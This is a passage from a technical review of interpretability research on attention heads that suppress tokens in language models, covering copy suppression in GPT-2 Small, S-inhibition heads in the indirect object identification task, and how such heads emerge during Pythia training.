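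The exceptions are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "to". The suppression is also less precise than the three steps imply. In 42 percent of the cases from real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90 percent of these, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest that the head suppresses a group of related tokens.

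For the QK matrix, the corresponding calculation uses the unembedding vector of one token as the query and the first MLP layer's output for another token as the key:

W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

Each row gives the attention scores that a predicted token would produce for every possible token in the context. In 95.7 percent of rows, the largest score was on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. If the model predicts "love", for example, the head would attend to "love" more than to any other token.

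A head that attends to repetitions of the current token might produce the same pattern, because GPT-2 Small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the query with the first MLP layer's output for the token, which represents a token present in the text rather than one the model predicts. The diagonal entries then ranked much lower in their rows, so L10H7 responds more specifically to predicted tokens than a repetition detector would.

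### How much of the head this explains

A head can have these weights and still do something else on most text. McDougall and colleagues therefore removed everything except copy suppression from L10H7's direct output and measured how much of the head's effect remained. They separated the output into the vectors that come from each source token and then applied two restrictions:

- From each source token's vector, they kept only the part that lies along that token's own unembedding vector, and only if it was negative. This removes any effect on unrelated tokens and any increase in the source token's logit.
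- They kept these vectors only for the 5 percent of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that position, according to the logit lens. They replaced all the others with averages.

They compared the result with an ablation of the head's whole direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − (mean KL divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (mean KL divergence with the direct effect ablated)

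If the restricted head reproduced the normal model's output distribution exactly, the score would be 100 percent. The score was 76.9 percent over OpenWebText and 88.1 percent on the 1 percent of positions where ablating the head changed the output most. Restricting the output explains most of the shortfall. That restriction alone gave 81.1 percent, while restricting only the source tokens gave 95.2 percent.

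How much of the effect the restricted head preserved depends on the metric. KL divergence measures how far the output distribution moves, whether the move helps or harms. The restricted head preserved 82 percent of the average change in loss, but only 45 percent of the absolute change in loss at each position, which doesn't allow increases and decreases to cancel. One reason is that L10H7 sometimes changes the logit of a correct token to which the model assigns very low probability. This noticeably changes the loss but barely changes the KL divergence, and the restriction on source tokens filters out such cases.

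McDougall and colleagues also applied the same restrictions to the other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, but many of the others scored above 50 percent. A score of 50 percent therefore would not identify another head as a copy suppressor, although L10H7's score of 76.9 percent does show that copy suppression is a good summary of that head's effect.

The procedure also keeps the head's actual attention weights, so it tests which source tokens matter but not whether the head chooses them as the second step describes. In the preprint of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried a stricter test, recalculating the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding vector. This preserved 25 percent of the head's effect, or 61 percent after adjustments.

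Something else in the query must therefore guide the attention. In IOI, McDougall and colleagues separated the attention score into the part that comes from Mary's unembedding direction and the part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributed slightly more to the preference for Mary over John. Both parts come largely from the name movers L9H6 and L9H9, so the head responds to the components that make the prediction, but not only through the predicted token's direction. They don't know what the perpendicular part represents, and they list this as one of the two main limitations of their work, along with uncertainty about other models.

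### Why the head hurts the answer in IOI but lowers the loss

L10H7 makes the right answer less likely in IOI but improves the model's predictions on ordinary text. Both are possible because the token the model is about to copy is always right in IOI but often wrong elsewhere.

Suppose the model gives a copied token a probability of p, and the token turns out to be right in a fraction q of such contexts. If a head lowers the token's logit by a small amount k, the token's own log probability falls by about k(1 − p), while every other token's log probability rises by about kp. The loss is the negative log probability of the right token, so the average change in loss is about

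k · [q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p] = k(q − p)

Suppressing a copied token lowers the loss whenever p, the probability the model gives that token, is greater than q, the fraction of the time it is correct. In IOI sentences, Mary is always the right answer by construction, so q is 1 and any suppression of Mary increases the loss.

The same trade-off applies to larger changes. If earlier layers give "love" a probability of 0.6 and "war" 0.2, and the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, the probabilities become 0.17 for "love" and 0.42 for "war". The loss then falls from 1.61 to 0.88 if "war" is right, but rises from 0.51 to 1.78 if "love" is right. This much suppression lowers the average loss if "love" is right in fewer than 37 percent of such contexts.

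Copy suppression can be useful overall without helping most of the time. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 raised the loss at almost as many positions in OpenWebText as it lowered it. Harmful effects are also common among heads that aren't negative. Most heads in the last three layers had a harmful direct effect at more than a quarter of positions, and L9H5 was harmful at most positions although its average effect was beneficial. We should therefore expect that, for many heads, removal raises the correct answer's logit on some subset of text, as it does for L10H7 on IOI. In IOI, the suppression is too weak to change the model's top prediction.

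### Entropy and overconfidence

If negative heads hedge, they should make the model less certain. McDougall and colleagues tested this with entropy, which is higher when a distribution spreads its probability over more tokens. They compared the entropy of the model's final output before and after subtracting each head's contribution from the logits. Most heads lowered the entropy. L10H7 raised it more than any other head, and two other negative heads, L11H10 and L8H10, also raised it noticeably.

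Higher entropy is an improvement only if the model was too confident, so they also measured calibration. If a model is well calibrated, tokens it gives a probability of 0.8, for example, are right 80 percent of the time. Their overconfidence score is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is overconfident because it always predicts with complete certainty. Most heads increased this score, while the three negative heads reduced it, L10H7 most of all.

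The paper adds that removing L10H7's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident. This contradicts the measurement, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more confident. The paper's claim probably has the direction reversed.

These results support the idea that L10H7 hedges, but they don't distinguish hedging from copy suppression. If the tokens the model is overconfident about are often tokens it has copied, suppressing copies will improve calibration as a side effect. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether better calibration is the head's purpose or incidental.

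### Anti-induction heads

Researchers had found similar heads in another task before anyone described copy suppression. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, they predict B when A appears again. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that some heads instead lower the logit of B, and McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads.

Copy suppression would explain anti-induction heads, which lower the logit of B after the pattern A B … A, without any separate mechanism. Once induction heads have predicted B, a copy suppression head attends to the earlier B and lowers its logit. To test this, McDougall and colleagues (2023 preprint) measured how much each head in a range of models lowered the correct token's logit on the indirect object identification (IOI) task and on repeated sequences of random tokens. Among heads that suppressed the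 correct token in both settings, suppression strength in one setting correlated strongly with suppression strength in the other. They report that L10H7 ranked highest on both measures.

Random sequences contain no names, subjects or indirect objects, so L10H7 can't be relying on the grammar of IOI sentences. Someone who had studied only one of the two tasks could easily have concluded that the head's role was specific to that task. However, when the researchers compared random sequences with ordinary text instead of IOI, and included larger models, they found some heads that suppressed copies in only one of the two settings.

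### Suppressing heads in other models

The detailed evidence above concerns one of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. In larger models, researchers have mostly tested whether some heads lower the logits of tokens they attend to, which is only part of the mechanism.

GPT-2 Medium is the closest match to GPT-2 Small. When McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on all its heads, the two clearest results came from two of the three heads with the most negative direct effects in IOI. They also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, a family of open models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. These models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout isn't necessary for these heads to form.

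McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copied tokens on ordinary text in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. The clearest were L26H28 in the smaller model and L30H24 in the larger. These heads had much smaller direct effects than those in GPT-2 Small, perhaps because models with more heads spread the same behaviour over more of them. In IOI, the effects were smaller still, and the heads didn't divide into positive and negative groups. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 solves the task differently, possibly without attending directly to Mary.

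Elhelo and Geva (2024) searched for such heads systematically in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. Their method, MAPS, analyzes a head's weights without running the model. It multiplies the head's OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding matrices to score, for every pair of tokens, how strongly attention to the first promotes the second. It then checks these scores against lists of pairs that express a relation, such as a country and its capital. For name copying, each name is paired with itself.

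MAPS defines a head as implementing name copying if, for at least 15 percent of the names, it promotes the name itself above all other tokens. To find heads that suppress names, it reverses the sign of the scores and applies the same threshold. In GPT-2 Small, MAPS classed all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. This confirms Wang and colleagues' findings about the OV matrices, though not entirely independently, because their copy score uses almost the same calculation. MAPS also associated each of the five heads with several other relations, so handling names is only part of what they do.

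Elhelo and Geva then counted these heads in six larger models:

| Model | Heads that copy names | Heads that suppress names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71 | 23 |
| Phi-2 | 25 | 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 9 |
| Pythia 12B | 23 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 | 8 |

The counts are not fully comparable, because the criterion was looser for the two Llama models. To allow for their larger vocabulary, a name only had to be among the three most promoted or suppressed tokens. Even so, only 8 of Llama-3.1 70B's 5,120 heads suppress names, compared with 23 of 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. Name suppression therefore also occurs in larger models, but in a smaller share of their heads.

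To check the scores against the models' behaviour, Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by a name. When they forced each head to attend only to the name, the heads' suppression of it correlated with their MAPS scores at 0.95 or more in the five models with reported results. With normal attention, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.95. The scores are therefore a good indicator of how strongly a head suppresses a name once it attends to it.

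However, MAPS doesn't use the QK matrix, so it can't determine whether a head attends to a name because earlier layers have predicted it. It would class a head that lowers the logit of every name it attends to as suppressing names, even if the head doesn't perform copy suppression. The same question arises for Gemma 3 12B, in which *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies heads that help lower an answer's probability when the prompt is negated. One of them does so partly by reading the answer's own tokens. Showing that heads in these models perform copy suppression would require the QK test and an ablation like the one that gave 76.9 percent for L10H7.

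### Why such heads form

A head's function in a trained model need not be the reason it formed. McDougall and colleagues make this distinction and offer three theories of how negative heads arise, which they call speculative.

The first theory is that the heads form to reduce overconfidence. Once a token's probability is close to 1, raising its logit further barely lowers the loss if the token is right but adds to the loss if it is wrong. The entropy and calibration results fit this theory, but they also fit the others.

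According to the second theory, the heads form to correct naive copying. Most words become more likely to appear in a text once they have appeared in it, so early heads learn to copy them, and later heads learn to suppress inappropriate copies. For example, naive copying would complete "All's fair in love and" with "love" instead of "war".

The third theory applies to models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In these models, the current token's embedding stays in the residual stream and tends to raise the logit for repeating that token. Negative heads might cancel this effect. The theory could explain why the strongest negative heads are in GPT-2 models, but not why Pythia models, which use separate matrices, have any.

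L10H7's failure to suppress function words doesn't help decide between the theories. These words have short unembedding vectors in GPT-2 Small, so the model is probably less confident about them and less likely to repeat them immediately. Seeing "the" once also barely helps predict whether it will come up again, so copying it in early heads would do little to improve predictions.

The overconfidence and naive copying theories overlap, because suppressing a copied token lowers the loss only if the model was too confident in it, as the formula k(q − p) shows. They differ on how confident the model has to be. The overconfidence theory requires probabilities close to 1, while under the naive copying theory a copied token with a probability of 0.1 is worth suppressing if it is right only 2 percent of the time. McDougall and colleagues propose examining checkpoints, copies of a model saved during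 training, to see how confident the wrong predictions were when the heads formed and whether the heads appeared together with copying.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) uses training checkpoints to study a closely related process in Pythia. Early in training, these models do worse than chance on IOI because they tend to predict the repeated name, John. The 160-million-parameter model reached its lowest accuracy at step 2,000, when it ranked Mary above John in only 32 percent of prompts. Its loss on ordinary text was falling throughout this period, so the drop in accuracy was specific to IOI.

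They traced part of the preference for the wrong answer to heads that copy John's name. They selected heads whose replacement helped the correct answer on one set of prompts, then tested them on different names and sentence templates. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences in which no name repeats, which avoids introducing a particular rival name. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.29 in the 410-million-parameter model, and 0.38 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Replacing only what the heads read at the first John with values for another name shifted their support toward that name, which confirms that they copy whichever name is there.

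The head that suppresses John in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model was almost inactive at this stage. It gave the second John less than 1 percent of its attention and barely lowered John's logit. Both effects grew as accuracy recovered. Dahiya and Blondin also inserted the trained head's weights into the early checkpoint. Across the three model sizes, this produced 35 to 68 percent of the improvement in logit difference that the model gained by the end of training.

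Harmful copying thus came before suppression, as the naive copying theory predicts. The model was far from certain when copying did harm, since John's average probability at the lowest point was only about 2 percent. This counts against the idea that suppression becomes useful only when confidence is extreme. However, the Pythia head lowers the logit of the wrong name, whereas L10H7 lowers the logit of the right one in the same task. The result makes the naive copying theory more plausible for L10H7 but doesn't test it directly.

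The same experiments show that a connection's sign can change during training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second John, in a few middle layers of the 160-million-parameter model, with its value from a sentence with another name in that position. This raised the logit difference by 0.95 at the early checkpoint and lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. Random vectors of the same length had nearly the same effects, so the effects come from losing the information about John, which at first hurt the answer and later helped it, rather than from the replacement name.

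Results from smaller models suggest that suppressing heads don't arise only to correct other heads' mistakes. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small transformers that learn to sort lists, in which one head copies tokens and another attends to the same tokens and suppresses them. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 comes after most of the copying heads and can read their predictions. In the sorting models, the two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output or respond to its mistakes. Its own output makes small adjustments to the copying head's. During training, one such head handled a steadily shrinking part of the vocabulary before it switched to suppression. Training can therefore produce a suppressing head even without the first step of copy suppression, in which earlier components make a prediction that the head can read.

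## Inhibition heads: suppression that helps the correct answer

L10H7 writes against the correct name in IOI, so removing it raises that name's logit. Four other heads in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit suppress attention instead of a logit, and removing them makes the correct name less likely. The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, and these four heads make them attend less to John, the subject, so they mostly copy Mary, the correct name. Wang and colleagues call the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

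### How they change the answer

Wang and colleagues found these heads by looking for what determines where the name movers attend. They already knew that the name movers copy names, so they didn't examine the values further. The key at Mary's position is also unlikely to matter much, because GPT-2 computes it only from the text up to that point, which doesn't include the second John and so can't show which name is repeated. That leaves the query at END, the last position.

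They therefore path-patched each earlier head's route to the name movers' queries, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 or L8H10 substantially lowered the logit difference. When they patched all four routes at once, the name movers attended more to the first John and less to Mary.

For example, suppose a name mover gives 0.4 of its attention to Mary, 0.4 to John and 0.2 to other tokens, and would add 10 to a name's logit if it gave that name all its attention. It then adds 4 to each name's logit. An inhibition head changes the query so that John's attention score, before the softmax, falls by 2. The attention becomes 0.61 to Mary, 0.08 to John and 0.31 to the other tokens, so the name mover now adds 6.1 to Mary's logit and 0.8 to John's.

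Removing the inhibition head would lower Mary's logit by 2.1 and raise John's by 3.2, although the head's output adds nothing directly to either logit. Direct logit attribution would therefore give the head a score of zero.

### The token signal and the position signal

The S-inhibition heads attend from END mainly to the second John, with an average weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues found that these heads pass two signals to the name movers. The token signal identifies the repeated name, so the name movers avoid attending to that name wherever it occurs. The position signal identifies where the name first occurred, so the name movers avoid attending to that position whatever token is there.

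To separate the two signals, the researchers ran the model on altered sentences, copied the outputs of all four heads into the run on the original sentence, and let everything after them recompute. They used three alterations:

- Replacing both names with unrelated ones in the same positions keeps the position signal but makes the token signal uninformative.
- Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") keeps the token signal and inverts the position signal.
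- Repeating Mary instead of John ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave") inverts both.

Combinations of these alterations gave every pairing of signals in the table, which shows the resulting logit difference between Mary and John.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

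Wang and colleagues summarise the results with a simple formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. T is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted signal. All six measured values are 0.14 to 0.45 higher than the formula predicts, but the formula captures the relative strength of the signals. Inverting only the position signal makes John the model's more likely answer, but inverting only the token signal does not. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same two signals and coefficients in its causal model of IOI.

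With both signals inverted, the name movers attend to John and copy that name, and the model predicts John over Mary almost as strongly as it normally predicts Mary over John. The S-inhibition heads therefore help the correct answer on ordinary IOI sentences only because the signals they pass on there are correct.

The S-inhibition heads barely attend to the first John, so they must get its position from earlier heads. At the second John, two duplicate token heads attend back to the first one, and two induction heads attend to the token just after it. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these earlier heads with their outputs on sentences with an altered position signal. This produced at least 88 percent of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position produced less than 8 percent of that drop.

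These early heads help the answer by supplying the S-inhibition heads' values. The duplicate token heads L3H0 and L0H1 also affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, where they appear to have the opposite effect on the logit difference. A head can therefore have both a helpful and a negative connection to the same later head, and ablating its whole output would measure only their combined effect.

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to consist mostly of the distance between the two Johns. Adding text before the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.57 compared with 3.56), which rules out a signal based on absolute position but not one based on the order of the names.

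Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, provide evidence for order. They split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into 64 components that each write along a single direction. They measured the attention that the name mover L9H9 gives to Mary minus the attention it gives to the first John. Deleting a head's component most strongly connected to L9H9's queries generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14 percent, although deleting the one in L7H3 had little effect by itself.

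They also replaced the output of L8H10 with a vector along one such direction. Scaling the vector one way made L9H9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was John. The vector came from the head's weights and contained no information about the sentence, so the direction itself must distinguish the first name from the second. Makelov and colleagues describe the dominant part of the signal the same way.

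### When inhibition falls on the right name

If the S-inhibition heads respond to repetition, repeating Mary as well should disrupt their effect. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's second mention. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave John a higher logit than Mary in 23 percent of cases. Inserting a sentence about John instead left the logit difference at 3.64 and the error rate at 0.4 percent, so the extra text alone did not cause the change.

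In sentences that repeat both names, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second Mary as well as the second John. Whatever they pass on from the second Mary would probably make the name movers attend less to the right answer. Wang and colleagues caution that they don't fully understand the mechanism in these sentences, and they didn't measure this part of the signal separately.

The model still gets most of these sentences right. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) suggests that this is because some of the heads, including L8H10, still attend more to the second John than to the second Mary, so they probably still suppress mainly the wrong name.

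### The same heads in a different task

In IOI, the inhibition heads use repetition to identify which name to avoid. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) examined Colored Objects, a task without this cue, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. After a solved example, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small did poorly on the task.

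GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colors, but it chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. This task and IOI shared 25 of their 32 most important heads. The mover heads that copy names in IOI copy colors here, and the two tasks also share many of the heads that detect repetition.

The two tasks differ mainly in what controls the mover heads' attention. In IOI, three inhibition heads keep the mover heads from attending to the wrong name. These are L12H3, L13H4 and a third head in layer 13, which the paper labels L13H13 in some places and L13H14 in others. In Colored Objects, the main influence comes from three "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the question and direct the mover heads' attention. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35 percent, about the same as random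 guessing.

Removing an inhibition head or a content gatherer can thus have the same effect on the answer. Attention weights show whether a component steers away from the wrong token or toward the right one, but a logit measurement doesn't. In the earlier example, lowering John's attention score by 2 increased the share of attention on tokens other than the names from 0.2 to 0.31. Raising Mary's score by 2 instead would have cut it to 0.06.

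The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects, but patching them raised the logit difference by about 1 to 3 percent, so they slightly hurt the correct answer. Merullo and colleagues found that the heads spread their attention over all the listed colors and the answer to the solved example, without favoring the wrong colors. The same heads therefore have helpful connections in IOI and weakly negative ones in Colored Objects.

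The researchers then supplied the missing information by forcing the three inhibition heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colors. They did the same with L19H1, a negative mover head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| L19H1 only | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
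| All four | 93.7% |

Every question that the model had answered correctly stayed correct. On those questions, changing all four heads reduced the mover heads' attention to the wrong colors by 8.7 percent on average and raised their attention to the right color by 2.7 percent. The mover heads' direct contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. L12H3 also somewhat lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, but Merullo and colleagues found this effect too small to explain the improvement.

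The experiment is strong evidence that the inhibition heads can steer the mover heads in a second task. It doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium could solve the task by itself, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose where the heads should attend. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the content gatherers, in layers 11 to 13, finish identifying the object too late for the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 to use the result.

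L19H1 was much less important in Colored Objects than in IOI. Without intervention, it attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, typically gave less than 5 percent of its attention to the colors, and accounted for only about 1 percent of the logit difference. In IOI, it was the most important head for the logit difference, which it increased. It attends to the second John and lowers John's logit, whereas L10H7 in GPT-2 Small attends to Mary and lowers Mary's logit. Both are negative heads, but removing L19H1 lowers the logit difference, while removing L10H7 raises it.

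### Four kinds of suppression

The sign of the removal effect depends on both what a component suppresses and whether the target is right or wrong.

| What the component suppresses | Removal effect on the correct answer's logit | Removal effect on the logit difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer's logit | Above zero | Above zero | L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, in IOI |
| A wrong answer's logit | About zero | Below zero | L19H1 in GPT-2 Medium, in IOI |
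| Attention to a wrong token | Usually below zero | Below zero | S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, in IOI |
| Attention to the right token | Usually above zero | Above zero | Part of the inhibition heads' effect in GPT-2 Medium, in Colored Objects |

The signs in the last two rows assume that the head receiving the signal copies what it attends to. The signs reverse if the head lowers the logits of attended tokens, as L10H7 does, so steering such a head away from Mary would raise Mary's logit. The second row also assumes that the component acts directly on the logits, since later heads could respond to its removal and also change the correct answer's logit.

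Copy suppression heads can help or hurt the correct answer, depending on the model. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that these heads help with IOI in the Pythia models, unlike in GPT-2 Small, because they lower the wrong name's logit. In Pythia, earlier layers already predict both names strongly, and the heads then suppress the name that occurs more often.

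### A sign that reverses during training

Dahiya and Blondin's Pythia experiments show that the sign can change with training as well as with the task. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model usually ranked John above Mary, with a mean logit difference of −0.753, but its top prediction was neither name on 98.67 percent of prompts.

The wrong preference also appeared in nine other training runs of the same size, which used different random seeds, data orders or initial weights. Their accuracy fell below chance, to an average low of 27.7 percent. Accuracy also fell below chance with new names, new templates or hand-written sentences with more varied wording.

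To find which positions were responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream in layers 3 to 5, one position at a time. The table shows the results for the second John.

| Residual stream at the second John | Logit difference at step 2,000 | Logit difference after training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| From a sentence with another name | +0.200 | −0.333 |
| Random vector | +0.167 | −0.336 |

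At step 2,000, disrupting the second John was enough to make the model score Mary above John on average, but after training it made the model score John higher.

The effect of disrupting the stream changed sign between the two stages at only one of the four positions tested, the second John. Disrupting it at Mary's position or at the token after the first John hurt the answer at both stages. Disrupting it at the first John improved the logit difference by more than 2 at both stages. So in the fully trained model, the first John still has a negative connection to the answer under this replacement, while the second John has a helpful one.

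Replacing the entire residual stream doesn't show which information in it was harmful. Dahiya and Blondin tested one candidate, a direction that indicates whether a name has appeared before. As they removed more of it at step 2,000, accuracy fell from 31.7 to as low as 23.0 percent. It should have risen if this information had caused the wrong preference. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The model may already have had some useful information about repetition, even though the second John's residual stream as a whole was hurting the answer.

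When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second John in the prompt with a third name, the logit difference at the low point rose by 0.833. Most of this increase came from a drop of 0.681 in the logit for John, the wrong answer, while Mary's logit rose by only 0.152. This suggests that some components promote John.

### Controls on the copying heads

The heads that copy John's name are the obvious candidates. A simple way to find them would be to replace each head in turn and keep those whose replacement helps the correct answer, but some heads would appear harmful by chance on the prompts used to select them, and the replacement itself could favor Mary or introduce a competing name.

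Dahiya and Blondin dealt with the first problem by using separate test prompts. They kept a head only if replacing it improved both the probability of the correct name and a stricter measure, the three-name margin. They then used other prompts to rank these heads, and fixed the set before measuring its effect. This left 21 of 144 heads in the 160-million-parameter model, 17 of 384 in the 410-million-parameter model and 22 of 128 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

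For the second problem, they used a control mean, which was each head's average output at END over sentences without a repeated name. These sentences covered many names, included each pair of names in both orders, and shared no names or templates with the test sentences.

The three-name margin is the correct name's logit minus the larger of two others, the repeated name's logit and the logit of a name absent from the prompt:

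margin = logit(Mary) − max(logit(John), logit(Alice))

The ordinary logit difference can improve just because John's logit falls, even if the model now favors Alice. For example, suppose the logits are 1 for Mary, 2 for John and 0.5 for Alice, and an intervention changes John's to 0 and Alice's to 1.5. The logit difference between Mary and John rises from −1 to +1, but the margin rises only from −1 to −0.5 because Alice now has the highest logit.

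| Model at its lowest accuracy | Change in logit difference (95% interval) | Change in three-name margin (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | +0.804 (0.529 to 1.132) | +0.501 (0.209 to 0.846) |
| Pythia 410M | +0.285 (0.179 to 0.388) | +0.226 (0.103 to 0.345) |
| Pythia 1B | +0.381 (0.165 to 0.640) | +0.139 (−0.064 to 0.404) |
| Pythia 160M, trained separately | +0.180 (0.004 to 0.362) | +0.115 (−0.072 to 0.292) |

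The heads reduced the preference for Mary over John in all four models. The evidence that they also reduced the preference for Mary over other names is weaker, since two of the four intervals include zero. These intervals account for differences between sentence templates, but they are uncertain because each experiment had only three or four templates.

The researchers also checked whether similar groups of heads would give the same result. They assembled 200 comparison groups from heads in the same layers with similar attention to the names and similar outputs. In the released 160-million-parameter model, replacing the selected heads changed the logit difference by +1.092 on the prompts used for this test, far more than replacing any comparison group did (at most +0.056). In the separately trained model, the selected heads' effect of +0.319 barely exceeded the largest comparison effect,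 +0.316.

These tests show that the heads were harmful, but not that they copied John's name. The evidence for copying comes from replacing what the heads read at the first John with values for another name. In the 160-million-parameter model, John's logit fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's logit rose by 2.257.

### The suppressing head that develops later

To trace the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin started from the fully trained models. In each model, they replaced each head's output with its average and selected the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. All three selected heads attend from END to the second John, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 Small, but their outputs also lower John's logit directly, so they belong at least partly in the second row of the table of suppression types. Some of their effect may also pass through the attention of later heads,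 because the replacement measures a head's total effect.

In the 160-million-parameter model, the head's attention to the second John jumped from under 1 percent at step 2,000 to 84.9 percent at step 3,000, and reached 93.4 percent by the end of training. The table shows the effect of copying the trained head's weights into the early model for each model size.

| Model | Suppressing head | Early logit difference | With the trained head | Fully trained model | Share of the gap closed |
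|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% |

In all three models, transplanting one head reversed the average preference. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed between −4.7 and 10.7 percent of the gap, so the benefit depends on which trained heads are transplanted. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 didn't bring accuracy above chance in either of the two models tested. Training therefore changed what the head computes, not only the size of its output.

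The suppressing head accounts for only part of the recovery. Replacing it in the fully trained models reduced the logit difference by 1.59 to 2.66, but accuracy remained between 78 and 99 percent. In the 410-million-parameter model, transplanting the suppressing head together with eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share of the gap closed to 88.1 percent.

### Why harmful heads can become useful

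When Dahiya and Blondin repeated the control-mean replacement on the early copying heads later in training, the benefit was much smaller and no longer consistent. In the released 160-million-parameter model, the same set of heads eventually became helpful.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) classifies L8H2 and L10H7 in Pythia 160M as name movers and L6H6 as an S-inhibition head. (This L10H7 is unrelated to the one in GPT-2 Small.) All three are among the 21 heads that Dahiya and Blondin found harmful early in training. The name movers may be harmful at first because they copy whichever name they attend to. Before other heads steer them away from John, they may promote the wrong name, and afterward the same copying promotes Mary. The overlap between the two lists makes this explanation plausible but doesn't test it.

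Other studies find that heads change roles during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the first induction heads to appear in three models with those present at the end of training, and found that only about a third of the heads in the two sets combined appeared in both. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that Pythia 1B first relies mainly on L15H7 to carry the information needed for subject–verb agreement, and later on L13H7. In these studies, different heads take over a function, whereas Dahiya and Blondin found that the contribution of the same heads, or of the same position, changes sign.

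Tigges and colleagues found that the overall method Pythia uses for IOI stays stable after it forms, even when individual heads change. This is compatible with an early reversal because their finding doesn't cover the stage at which the copying heads do harm. They regard circuits from checkpoints with poor task performance as generally not meaningful.

### How far the result extends

Dahiya and Blondin identified the copying and suppressing heads only in Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and in a 1B OLMo model, they replaced only the residual stream at the second John. Its effect also changed from positive to negative during training, though in OLMo it was only +0.045 early on, compared with −5.137 after training. These models may go through a similar reversal without using the same mechanism.

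The reversal doesn't occur in every task. In one task, the model had to supply a later year to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1723. In all three main models, replacing the residual stream at the last two digits of the starting year helped early in training and hurt at the end. For subject–verb agreement, replacing the stream at a distracting noun had a small positive effect throughout, changing only from +0.020 to +0.022.

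It is also unclear why harmful copying develops before suppression. Suppressing a repeated name may become useful only after the model has learned to copy it, or the order may come from the training data. Dahiya and Blondin showed that the data can be enough to produce this order in a very simple case. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols, where the right answer was usually the last symbol but was the middle one if the first and last matched. In all ten runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance during training, and in nine, the effect of replacing the repeated symbol changed from helpful to harmful. This doesn't show that Pythia learns the same way. Dahiya and Blondin suggest changing the training data or intervening on copying during training to see how this affects suppression.

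## Suppression in factual recall, instructions and negation

In IOI, L10H7 lowers the right answer's logit by attending to that answer earlier in the prompt. The prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain "Paris", so the head can't attend to it. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that L10H7 and L11H10 still lower the right answer's logit in GPT-2 Small.

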